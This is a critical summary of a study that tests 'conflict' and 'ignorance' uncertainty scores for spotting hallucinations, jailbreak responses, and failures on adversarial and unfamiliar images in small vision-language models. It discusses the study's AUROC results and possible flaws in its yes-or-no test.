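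Huang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters or fewer on four kinds of input: questions that tend to produce hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image), jailbreaks that try to make the model produce harmful content, adversarial images, and unfamiliar (OOD) images. The table gives the AUROC for separating bad answers from good ones, averaged over the models.

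| Input | Conflict | Ignorance | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination questions | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 (entropy) |
| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 (HiddenDetect) |
| Adversarial images | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 (length-adjusted entropy) |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 (HiddenDetect) |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.707 (HiddenDetect) |

HiddenDetect detects jailbreaks by looking for signs of refusal inside the model. Methods that sample ten answers and compare them did worse on average, at about 0.63, and took roughly nine times as long as producing one answer. Computing conflict and ignorance adds only a few thousandths of a second.

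Conflict improves average AUROC by about 0.10 over the best baseline, but nearly all of that gain comes from adversarial and unfamiliar images. For hallucinations, conflict beats ordinary entropy by only 0.02. The paper calls the average gain a relative improvement of about 10%, but it is an absolute difference.

Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from conflict, and that failures on unfamiliar images come mainly from ignorance. The averages fit this, but results vary by model. On InternVL2.5, the ignorance score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.611 for the conflict score. On Qwen2.5-VL, both scores detected jailbreaks at close to chance (about 0.54), while HiddenDetect reached 0.842.

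Ignorance's score of 0.948 on unfamiliar images measures how well it identifies wrong answers about those images, not how well it recognizes unfamiliar images, since all the images in that test are unfamiliar. If the result holds up, a score meant to measure missing knowledge can predict errors very well on unfamiliar inputs.

However, the high AUROCs on this yes-or-no test may be misleading. Three of the four models scored at least 0.997, but two of those three answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly, when guessing would normally get about half right. The correct answers may have been mostly "yes" or mostly "no", or the automatic grader, which compares the wording of each answer with a reference, may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. In either case, ignorance could separate right from wrong answers by their wording. Testing it on equal numbers of "yes" and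 "no" questions, with answers in a fixed format, would help rule this out.
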